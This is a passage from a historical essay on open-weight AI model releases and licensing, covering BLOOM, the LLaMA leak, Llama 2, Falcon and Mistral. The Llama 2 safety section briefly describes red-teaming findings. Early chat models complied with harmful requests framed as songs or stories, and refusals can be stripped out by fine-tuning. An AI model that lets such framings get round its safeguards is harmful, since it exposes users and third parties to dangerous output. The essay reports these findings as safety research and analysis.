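BigScience, a research workshop that Hugging Face coordinated, released BLOOM on 12 July 2022. More than a thousand researchers had joined the project, and *BLOOM* (2022) credits several EleutherAI members, including Stella Biderman. The model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, whereas OPT's training data was mostly English. BigScience trained it between March and July on Jean Zay, a publicly funded supercomputer near Paris, so unlike EleutherAI, it did not depend on a company's chips.

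Anyone could download BLOOM and use it commercially if they accepted a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). The licence forbids, among other things, breaking the law, harming children, spreading false information to hurt somebody, giving medical advice, and publishing machine-written text without saying so. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same rules on the recipient. Because of these restrictions on use, BLOOM would not meet the Open Source Initiative's later definition of open-source AI.

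BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anybody could download, 25 months after OpenAI announced the API. Shevlane estimated the comparable delay for GPT-2 at 4 to 7 months. Cameron, an OpenAI employee, had guessed that the cost of computing would protect GPT-3 for a year at best.

### Which limits could a developer enforce?

| Model | Who could get the weights | What users could do | What the developer could do about a breach |
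|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nobody in the public; Microsoft held an exclusive licence | Build approved products through the API | Detect some abuse in the text and close the account |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Anyone | Almost anything | Very little, as the licence set few limits |
| OPT-175B | Approved applicants | Non-commercial research, with some subjects banned | End the licence or sue, though the files remained with the user |
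| BLOOM | Anyone | Anything outside the list of forbidden uses | Sue, if the breach came to light |

Meta's records of whom it had approved would help it trace a breach to an institution. BigScience did not screen users. A company that employs lawyers and sells to hospitals might follow BigScience's list of prohibited uses, but an anonymous spammer had little reason to.

These differences also shaped the evidence on misuse. In *OpenAI's comment to the NTIA on open model weights*, OpenAI (2024) told the US government agency that it had been able to disrupt state-backed hackers who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only because the hackers did not have the weights. OpenAI was defending its business model, but a developer can indeed cut off access to a model only while it controls the weights.

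The known cases involving downloadable models came to light because somebody publicised them. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse, and let bots running the model post there. He then described the experiment in a video, and Hugging Face blocked downloads of his modified model. The original GPT-J stayed available.

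By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only the joint sixth-largest freely available language model. EleutherAI decided that researchers no longer depended on it for models and turned to studying how models work. That November, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it within days. For its next general language model, LLaMA, Meta again required people to apply for access, as it had for OPT-175B.

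## The LLaMA leak and Llama 2's commercial licence, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company was committed to an open model of research, according to BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023). But people had to apply for the weights of all four models. This was stricter than Meta's release of OPT, when people had to apply for OPT-175B but anyone could download the smaller models.

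In its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta gave much the same reason for the release as it had for OPT-175B, saying that outside researchers needed access to work on faults such as bias and misinformation. It again barred commercial use and would decide on each application individually.

### The leak and the takedown requests

On Friday 3 March, a user of the 4chan forum posted a torrent of all four models. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the files from one another's computers, so there is no central copy for anyone to delete. An engineer who had obtained LLaMA through Meta compared the two sets of files and found they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

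Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, found the torrent slow. He noticed a private download link in the files he had already received, which Meta had sent to the leaker and which still worked. He shared it on Twitter, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. Presser told The Verge that he was at a party at 2 a.m. when the link went dead. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to Cloudflare, whose storage service doesn't charge for downloads. Distributing a model of this size to many people would normally have cost him thousands of dollars.

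Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The company also said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023).

Meanwhile, Meta asked websites to remove the model. Hugging Face staff member osanseviero posted a notice in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested the removal of one LLaMA page, and invited both sides to discuss it in public. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's page. GitHub applied it to that page and its copies, 403 in all. But the page held only a short script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, so removing it did not affect the torrent. The legal basis was also uncertain, because courts had not decided whether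 copyright protects weights, which a training program produces automatically.

### Why the approval process could not hold

Meta checked people before sending them the files, then relied on their promise to follow the licence. This kind of control fails as soon as one recipient breaks the promise, which becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 49% with 668 recipients, the number Meta had approved for OPT-175B by July 2022, and over 99% with 5,000.

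Presser assumed that Meta had made a separate link for each applicant and could identify the leaker by looking up the one in the torrent. Such tracing might deter some people, but it would not bring the files back. Sharing the model with a smaller group, like the four institutions that studied GPT-2 under contract, would have lowered the odds of a leak but excluded most of the researchers Meta wanted to help. An API would have prevented this kind of leak but given researchers less freedom.

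Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which published its own models freely, thought the leak was harmful for another reason. She told The Verge that if people do not respect a developer's good-faith attempt to share a model, others will find it harder to release theirs.

### Why it spread so fast

LLaMA was worth copying because it was small for its ability. Developers had mostly improved language models by adding parameters, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a given training budget, a smaller model trained on more text did better. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained small models on even more text, because a developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. Under Hoffmann's method, a model with 10 billion parameters would be trained on about 200 billion tokens. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion,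 and the model was still improving.

LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. Touvron and colleagues gave scores for both models on seven tests of common sense. LLaMA led on five, including a set of yes-or-no questions where it scored 78.1 to GPT-3's 60.5. GPT-3 led on the other two by about a point.

The hardware people needed depended heavily on the model's size. The table gives estimates of the memory needed to store each model's weights at different levels of precision.

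| Model | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 350 GB | 175 GB | 88 GB |

The largest LLaMA model, when stored at 8 bits per weight, fitted on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. One user reported running it on a rented A100 for $1.50 an hour. OPT-175B and BLOOM were already available but were too large for one chip, and a model that fitted on one was useful to far more people.

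Meta trained the largest version of LLaMA on 2,048 A100s for about 21 days, or roughly a million chip-hours, but Presser downloaded all four versions, 235 GB in total, in 98 minutes.

At first, Twitter users posted rambling, repetitive output from LLaMA and concluded that the model was poor. Presser traced much of the problem to the settings in Meta's sample code, which did nothing to discourage repetition and made word choice too random. After he changed them, he thought LLaMA came close to GPT-3. Unlike a chatbot, it still continued whatever text it received, so users had to type an opening such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" instead of asking a question.

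### llama.cpp, Alpaca and Vicuna

In his interview on 6 March, Presser predicted that a research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within about a year, and that people would then run it on their laptops. Both happened in a cruder form within days.

On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a laptop by storing the weights at 4 bits each. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook Pro. His machine had 64 GB of memory, about ten times what the 4-bit weights required.

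Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca. They had paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and responses with a GPT-3.5 model. They spent less than $100 on computing to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA on these examples, a form of distillation. In a blind comparison by the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times. The team soon took its public demo offline because of the cost and the model's false statements. It also held back the weights while discussing them with Meta.

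Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its makers, most of them at Californian universities, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. They put the cost at around $300. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, score answers to 80 questions, and claimed that Vicuna reached over 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They described the test as "non-scientific", but others often left that out when repeating the figure. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users needed LLaMA's weights to reconstruct the model.

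The cost figures were accurate but covered only the last step. Alpaca's $600 did not include what Meta had spent to train the base model or what OpenAI had spent to train the model that wrote the examples.

### How good the imitations were

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tested the claims of parity by building such models themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

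The team then ran tests with known answers, covering factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming. The imitations did no better on these than the plain LLaMA models, and training on more imitation data sometimes made them worse. They had learned ChatGPT's writing style but not its knowledge. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best imitation produced an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. Raters who lacked specialist knowledge or had little time missed such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the raters', which casts doubt on Vicuna's score.

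Imitation did work for a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate about 6,000 factual questions and answers of a particular kind, and fine-tuning LLaMA on them brought its accuracy on that kind of question close to ChatGPT's. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. The experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the raters saw no programming questions, but the conclusion about base models matters for release decisions. Outsiders could cheaply give a model a pleasant conversational style, but its underlying ability still depended on whoever had paid for the original training.

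### "We Have No Moat"

By then the mistaken belief in parity had reached Google. On 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google employee, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a moat being an advantage that keeps competitors away. The memo argued that outside developers had solved problems in weeks that Google still considered open, and that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. It also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. It named Meta as the clear winner, because the leaked model was Meta's and outsiders were improving it for free.

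The memo was one employee's opinion, and SemiAnalysis did not present it as Google's policy. The employee had a good case on speed, price and the appeal of a model that people could run privately and adapt. The claim that open models had nearly caught up in quality depended partly on evaluations like Vicuna's, which Gudibande and colleagues undermined later that month. Their paper cites the memo as an example of the belief they were testing.

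If programmers write their tools for LLaMA, Meta can use those tools with its later models, so the argument about Meta does not depend on parity.

### The predictions of harm

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, called the release a terrible idea and told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, who had defended GPT-2's staged release and had since co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worried about undiscovered abilities. He wrote that each widely distributed model was another roll of the dice, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, because the law-abiding public still had no proper access while every malicious actor could get the model.

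Others expected little damage. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models but there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count students' cheating or error-filled articles, since those responsible did not intend harm. Presser recalled that people had made similar predictions about the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which nobody worried about four years later. He accepted that models might one day be too dangerous to run at home but thought they were not yet.

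On 6 June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but said Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They expected spammers and other criminals to adopt it. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from somebody pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. They asked Meta how it had chosen who received the model, whether it had considered an API instead, and what it had done since to track misuse.

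The senators were right that LLaMA lacked safeguards, because Meta had published a model that continued text and had not trained it to refuse anything. But their examples of misuse were mild. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca's demonstration had given wrong and troubling answers. *Runaway LLaMA* also describes a chatbot on the messaging service Discord that users prompted to produce hate speech, though its creator said he had downloaded the model legitimately. The letter named no victim of fraud committed with LLaMA. It did mention malware, phishing and financial fraud involving ChatGPT, which was easier to use and whose weights OpenAI had kept private.

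These cases fall far short of the wave that Ladish predicted, but abuse of a downloaded model often goes unseen, so a comparison of known cases understates the harm from LLaMA. Ladish's prediction was also about volume, and testing it would require knowing how much spam criminals would have sent without LLaMA. They already had ChatGPT, GPT-NeoX-20B and human writers. LLaMA gave them a fairly capable model that was cheap to run, never refused requests and required no account that a company could close.

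### Llama 2

Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in partnership with Microsoft. This time it permitted commercial use, and anyone who filled in a form and accepted the licence could download the weights.

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes published (billions of parameters) | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 7, 13, 70 |
| Access | Approved applicants | Anyone who accepted the licence |
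| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed, with exceptions |
| Chat version | None | Yes, trained to refuse harmful requests |
| Training text | 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Longest input | About 2,000 tokens | About 4,000 tokens |

Meta argued that an open approach would let more people find and fix problems in the models, and would give businesses and start-ups tools they could not afford to build. It said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, said it wanted to give developers a choice of models. It offered Llama 2 through its cloud service, Azure, so it could earn money from customers who preferred not to use OpenAI's.

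The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023), gave a more technical reason. BLOOM, LLaMA and Abu Dhabi's Falcon matched older closed models such as GPT-3, but none could replace a finished product like ChatGPT. Companies had improved those products with a great deal of human feedback, and outsiders could not see how. Meta therefore published Llama 2-Chat, a version fine-tuned for conversation, with a detailed description of its methods. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. It was much weaker at programming, solving 29.9% of one set of problems, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4.

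Meta disclosed less about Llama 2's training data than it had about LLaMA's. In the LLaMA paper, its researchers had listed each source and its share, including Books3, a collection of books that Presser had assembled and that formed part of EleutherAI's Pile. On 7 July 2023 the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, alleging that training LLaMA on their books infringed their copyright, according to Meta's lawyers, Cooley (2023). Eleven days later the Llama 2 paper described its data as a new mix from publicly available sources, excluding data from Meta's products and services. The suit may not have prompted the change, since the researchers had probably written most of the paper by then.

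### The terms of the licence

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2, and three of its terms went beyond what a permissive licence would contain.

A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Because the count was fixed at that date, the clause applied only to a handful of companies that were already enormous, and a start-up that later grew past 700 million users would not be affected. Meta could give the model to nearly everyone while denying it to its largest rivals.

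Licensees also could not use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. This ruled out training a model from another family on Llama 2's outputs, the technique behind Alpaca and Vicuna. Work done with Llama 2 would therefore tend to strengthen Meta's models. Meta could not easily enforce the ban on downloaded copies.

Llama 2's acceptable-use policy prohibited purposes including violence, terrorism, child exploitation, military use, weapons, illegal drugs, fraud, disinformation and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. BigScience had attached a similar list to BLOOM, and both were hard to enforce against anonymous users.

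Meta called Llama 2 open source, although the licence's limits on users and uses put it outside the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### The safety testing, and the model Meta held back

Meta had done much more to prepare Llama 2 for the public than it had for LLaMA. Over 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to get harmful responses from the chat models, a practice called red-teaming. They found that early versions often complied with harmful requests framed as a song or story, or written in cheerful language. Some versions warned that the material was inappropriate but then supplied it. Meta used these conversations in further training. Touvron and colleagues measured progress by how many times an hour one tester could write a prompt that produced a violation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

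The testers also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues wrote only that the findings were marginal and that they had mitigated them.

In a separate evaluation with about 2,000 hostile prompts, raters found that Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules about as often as ChatGPT, or less often. Touvron and colleagues warned that those rules probably favoured their own models. They tested only English outputs.

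One example in the Llama 2 paper closely resembles the senators' test. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote a plea from a stranded robbery victim. After safety training, the model refused. This training protected ordinary users of the chat version but did little against a determined scammer, because Meta also published the base models, which had no such training, and anyone could remove the chat models' refusals by fine-tuning.

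Meta trained a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, but delayed its release for lack of time to red-team it sufficiently. Its automatic safety scores showed no unusual problems. It was the most truthful of the four chat models on one test, scoring 67.2% against 64.1% for the largest, and almost none of its output was toxic. The delay had a limited effect on risk because Meta released the more capable 70-billion-parameter model immediately. In August Meta published Code Llama, a set of programming models that included one with 34 billion parameters.

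### Did the leak cause the open licence?

The leak may have forced Meta to loosen access to its models, though the timing doesn't prove it. Meta's limits on access to LLaMA had failed in a week, outsiders had shown what they could do with the weights, and less than five months later Meta let almost anyone use the next version.

Meta intended to release more models before the leak happened, so part of that story is wrong. Touvron and colleagues wrote in the February LLaMA paper that they planned to release larger models, and Llama 2 began training in January 2023, according to its model card. Meta also did not respond to the leak by ending gated access. In March it defended its existing strategy to reporters, and it was still sending takedown notices 17 days after the torrent appeared.

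On a call with investors in late April, Zuckerberg gave a business reason for allowing commercial use. Most companies that trained large models sold access to them, he said, whereas Meta would benefit if the industry adopted its tools as a standard and helped to improve them. In their letter, the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had also described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Competition may have mattered too, since Falcon's developer had adopted a permissive licence at the end of May.

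The leak could still have influenced the decision by making Zuckerberg's argument more convincing. He needed evidence that outsiders would build on a Meta model, and llama.cpp and Vicuna provided it within a month. But Alpaca came from the kind of institution that Meta's approval process was meant to serve, and Meta might have seen similar work without a leak, though less of it. The 100,000 requests are also ambiguous, because some applicants probably heard of LLaMA only through the leak. Meta executives' public statements support a commercial motive that the leak may have strengthened. Showing that the leak was decisive would require evidence that in February Meta planned to keep Llama 2 for researchers.

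## Falcon and Mistral: open weights from Abu Dhabi and Paris

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi put its 40-billion-parameter Falcon model under a permissive licence seven weeks before Meta opened Llama 2 to businesses. TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an arm of the Abu Dhabi government. The Falcon models are named after the national bird of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

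*Man on a Mission*, Thomas's profile of ATRC secretary general Faisal Al Bannai, says ATRC's task is to make Abu Dhabi a leading research centre that attracts talent from around the world. Al Bannai decided to give the models away. According to TIME, he reasoned that if they were as good as his team's tests showed, publishing them would raise the country's credibility and attract skilled people. TII's public statements also mention transparency and support for innovation. *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, an article on its website, adds the diplomatic aim of making the UAE a neutral supplier for developing countries that would otherwise depend on the United States or China.

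A government that wants a reputation gains most when many people use its model. But TII's first licence asked successful users to pay.

### A royalty that lasted six days

TII published Falcon-40B on 25 May 2023. The Abu Dhabi Media Office called it "open source for research and commercial use", but its licence (TII, 2023) required companies to ask for permission before making money from the model. Unless TII set another rate, they then owed 10% of any revenue above $1 million a year that they earned through Falcon. The licence also counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative, so companies could not avoid the fee by distilling the model.

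On 31 May TII dropped the royalty and moved Falcon-40B to Apache 2.0. In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), it attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and said that open access would strengthen the UAE's position as a global leader in AI. TII probably gave up little revenue, since few companies would have passed the $1 million threshold soon. At the time, Falcon-40B led Hugging Face's leaderboard, which ranked open models by their scores on standard tests. According to *Falcon Ascends*, it had narrowly beaten LLaMA.

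TII had trained Falcon-40B on a trillion tokens, mostly from web pages that it had filtered and deduplicated. It also published 600 billion tokens of this web data, called RefinedWeb. To encourage people to build on the model, it invited research proposals and promised computing power to the best ones. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) reported that ATRC's investment arm, VentureOne, would back commercial ideas.

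### Falcon-180B

In September 2023 TII released a model with 180 billion parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that training took 43,500 petaflop-days of computing, about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 12 times the estimate for GPT-3. TII used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. Almazrouei and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the model was one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large.

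The Falcon team's evidence for this was strongest on tests of language and common sense. On one set of these tasks, Falcon-180B averaged 77.1, against 77.5 for PaLM-2 Large. The team took other companies' scores from those companies' own papers.

| Test | Falcon-180B | Llama 2, 70 billion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 89.0 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 70.6 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.5 |
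| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 30.5 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Almazrouei and colleagues wrote that Falcon-180B "systematically" beat GPT-3.5, but that comparison covered four tasks and left out programming, where GPT-3.5 was far ahead. Their experiments also showed how much such scores depend on the wording of a test. On one set of science questions, listing the possible answers in the prompt raised Falcon-180B's score from 63.7 to 83.5, a much larger difference than the gap between Falcon-180B and Llama 2 in any row of the table.

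The Decoder (2023) noted that Falcon 180B stood just ahead of Llama 2 in Hugging Face's ranking despite using four times as much computing for training. It was also more than twice as large. Its weights fill 360 GB at 16 bits, and TII expected users to need about eight data-centre chips to run it. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) argues that this undercut one of the main advantages of open models, that people can run them on ordinary hardware.

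Almazrouei and colleagues conceded part of this. Meta had kept its models small, while TII had put more of its computing power into model size, partly because it did not know at the start of training how much clean text it would have. Falcon models could also take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, half of Llama 2's limit.

### The ban on shared hosting

TII replaced Apache 2.0 with its own licence for the larger Falcon-180B. The new licence was royalty-free and allowed companies to build and sell products with the model, but offering the model to others through a shared API, whether for running or fine-tuning it, required a separate agreement. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, TII explained that a cloud company could still rent machines to a customer who ran a private copy. Users also had to follow an acceptable use policy that TII could change at any time.

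Shared hosting matters most for a model this large. A provider can serve hundreds of customers from the same eight chips and charge each a little, whereas a customer with a private copy has to pay for all eight. Researchers with their own machines hardly noticed the clause. A volunteer project that let people run large models across one another's computers made no money, but still wasn't sure whether it could legally add Falcon.

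Falcon's hosting clause applied to hosts of any size, whereas Llama 2's licence excluded only companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users. Alek Tarkowski suggested in Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) that the clause protected Amazon, which had supplied the computing for training and now offered the model to its own cloud customers. He acknowledged that no information about the partnership was public. TII may have just wanted a share of the hosting revenue. Tarkowski also objected to TII's description of the model as "open access", a term that normally refers to academic publishing, and thought such labels weakened the meaning of open source. Some users also complained, including one who wrote in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* that it was disappointing to see TII go back to restrictive licensing after the success of the earlier models.

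### Smaller Falcons

TII has not published a larger language model since. Falcon 2, released in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon 3, released that December, had 10 billion. Falcon H1R, released in January 2026, has 7 billion parameters and works through a problem in steps before answering. TII (2026) reported that it scored 88.1% on a set of competition maths problems, against 86.2% for a rival with twice as many parameters. TII released all of these models under its own licence.

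The institute has also concentrated on Arabic, which the large American developers have served less well. The largest Falcon-H1 Arabic model, with 34 billion parameters, scored 75.36% on an Arabic-language leaderboard, ahead of models twice its size from Meta and Alibaba, according to TII's announcement of the series (2026). On 7 October 2026 TII announced three more models, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). TII designed the main one, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Emirati, to understand the dialect and idioms of the UAE, according to Al-Ittihad (2026), also an Emirati newspaper.

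Other institutions in Abu Dhabi have since released larger or more open models. In 2025 a local university and G42, the country's leading AI company, launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model. In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models published six models with their training data and code (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026), whereas TII had released only part of the data for its models.

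### What Abu Dhabi gained

The UAE's clearest gain was in reputation. Al Bannai later told TIME that two years earlier few people would have put the country on the map of AI. He was judging his own project, but a state laboratory had led a public ranking ahead of Meta, and the foreign press had covered it. ATRC thought the result justified more funding and pledged $300 million to a Falcon Foundation in 2024, according to TII's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off*.

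It is harder to credit Falcon with the chips and partners Abu Dhabi gained later. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in April 2024, and in 2025 the US government approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42. But G42 did not build Falcon, and the US government's main concern in the chip talks was keeping the technology from China. Falcon may have helped by showing that Abu Dhabi could use the chips well, but its rulers' money and diplomacy would have mattered without the model.

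TII assembled a team that could train a model of GPT-3's size, but several of the Falcon paper's main authors, including Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow, soon founded Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris.

There is much less evidence that people used the models. Microsoft listed Falcon-40B in its cloud catalogue, but that shows only that customers could choose it. TII says organisations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East have adopted Falcon for work in healthcare and energy, but doesn't say how many. Llama 2 appeared seven weeks after Falcon-40B became free. By TII's own measurements, Falcon-40B was slightly weaker than the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Meta had held back, and programmers had already built their tools around Meta's models. RefinedWeb may have had more influence than any of the Falcon models. Guilherme Penedo, who led it, moved to Hugging Face and led FineWeb,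 a larger public dataset that many developers now use.

### Mistral 7B arrives by torrent

In the month Falcon-180B came out, Mistral AI, a Paris company with about twenty employees, released a model one twenty-fifth the size. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had founded the company that spring. Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA at Meta, and Mensch had worked with Hoffmann at DeepMind on the finding that smaller models trained on more text did better. Investors gave them €105 million in June, before they had a product.

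On 27 September 2023 Mistral posted a torrent link on X, without explanation, to Mistral 7B, a model with 7.3 billion parameters released under Apache 2.0. Somebody had leaked LLaMA by torrent in March, but this time the developer itself chose the method. Users did not have to fill in a form to get the model, and a good home computer could run it. Mistral then claimed in a post that the model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test the company had tried.

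The founders argued that a handful of companies were about to control a technology everyone would depend on, and would decide behind closed doors what it could and could not say. With open weights, outsiders could look for bias and faults, and businesses could adapt a model without asking its maker. The founders pointed to Linux and web browsers as cases where open software had become the standard. They also planned to sell hosted services and better models to companies, which a free model would advertise.

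Mistral had published a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and people soon showed that it would explain how to kill someone. Mistral had warned in its post that the model had no moderation mechanism and said it hoped to work on guardrails with the community. Paul Röttger, who tests the safety of language models, complained that the company had released it without any safety evaluation. Two months earlier, Meta had published pages of safety evaluation results for Llama 2.

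As with Llama 2, refusals would not have stopped a determined abuser, which limits the extra harm Mistral's choice could do. But most people who download a model do not modify it. A small company that put Mistral 7B behind a help page got a chatbot that might give dangerous advice to a child or a person in distress, and the company had no test results showing how often this might happen. In a paper two weeks later, Mistral reported that the model refused all of 175 harmful requests when given a short instruction, which whoever ran the model could choose to place before each conversation.

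### Mixtral and Miqu

On 8 December 2023 Mistral posted another torrent, containing Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that used 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token. It therefore ran about as fast as a 13-billion-parameter model, though at 16 bits it still needed about 93 GB of memory. Mistral reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 on most standard tests. Mistral again used the Apache 2.0 license, so people no longer had to accept Meta's terms to get an open model of roughly that quality.

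Three days later Mistral opened its own API and announced that it had raised about €385 million. The API offered Mistral 7B, Mixtral and a third, better model called Mistral Medium, whose weights Mistral did not publish. Its move towards closed models therefore began in December 2023, before its deal with Microsoft.

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. Its answers resembled Mistral Medium's, and some testers thought it came close to GPT-4. Mensch confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old version. He added that Mistral had made it by further training Llama 2, to have something to show customers quickly, and had finished on the day it released Mistral 7B.

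Mistral reacted very differently from Meta, which had spent March 2023 sending takedown notices. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might give credit, and the files stayed up. He could be relaxed because Mistral had better models by then. The leak showed that a company known for European independence had first served its customers with a model built on Meta's weights, and that weights shared privately with customers can leak just as gated weights can.

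### Mistral Large, Microsoft and the AI Act

Mistral announced Mistral Large, its strongest model so far, on 26 February 2024. Anyone could pay to use it through Mistral's API or Microsoft's Azure cloud, and some customers could install it on their own machines under contract, but the public could not download it. Microsoft, already OpenAI's biggest backer, invested €15 million in Mistral as part of the deal. Mensch told reporters that the company needed paid products to finance its research and that it would keep both an open and a commercial line of models.

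The announcement angered some members of the European Parliament because of the previous autumn's negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, a law that sets rules according to risk. In November 2023, as the law was being finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. Mensch argued that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. Supporters of this position said that strict rules would crush Europe's own developers, and Mistral was their best example.

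Negotiators agreed on a compromise on the night of 8 December, the same day Mistral released Mixtral by torrent. It kept binding rules for general-purpose models but exempted freely licensed models from some of those rules, unless a model posed a "systemic risk". Eleven weeks later Mistral sold its best model through an American company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament who had worked on the law, said the argument about European champions seemed to have been a front for big technology companies.

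The timing makes her suspicion understandable, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft shaped Mistral's lobbying. Mistral Large also did not qualify for the exemption, which required open weights. The episode does weaken the argument that governments should regulate a company more lightly because it is open. Mistral could change its licence for the next model, but the law would last much longer.

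### Mixed licences

Mistral kept its promise of two model lines, but models moved between them. In July 2024 it released the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence for research and other non-commercial use. Businesses had to use the paid API or buy a licence. Willison pointed out in *Mistral Large 2* that this was less open than Meta's newest Llama, released a day earlier. The terms resembled LLaMA's original ones, except that there was no application form.

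| Date | Model | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
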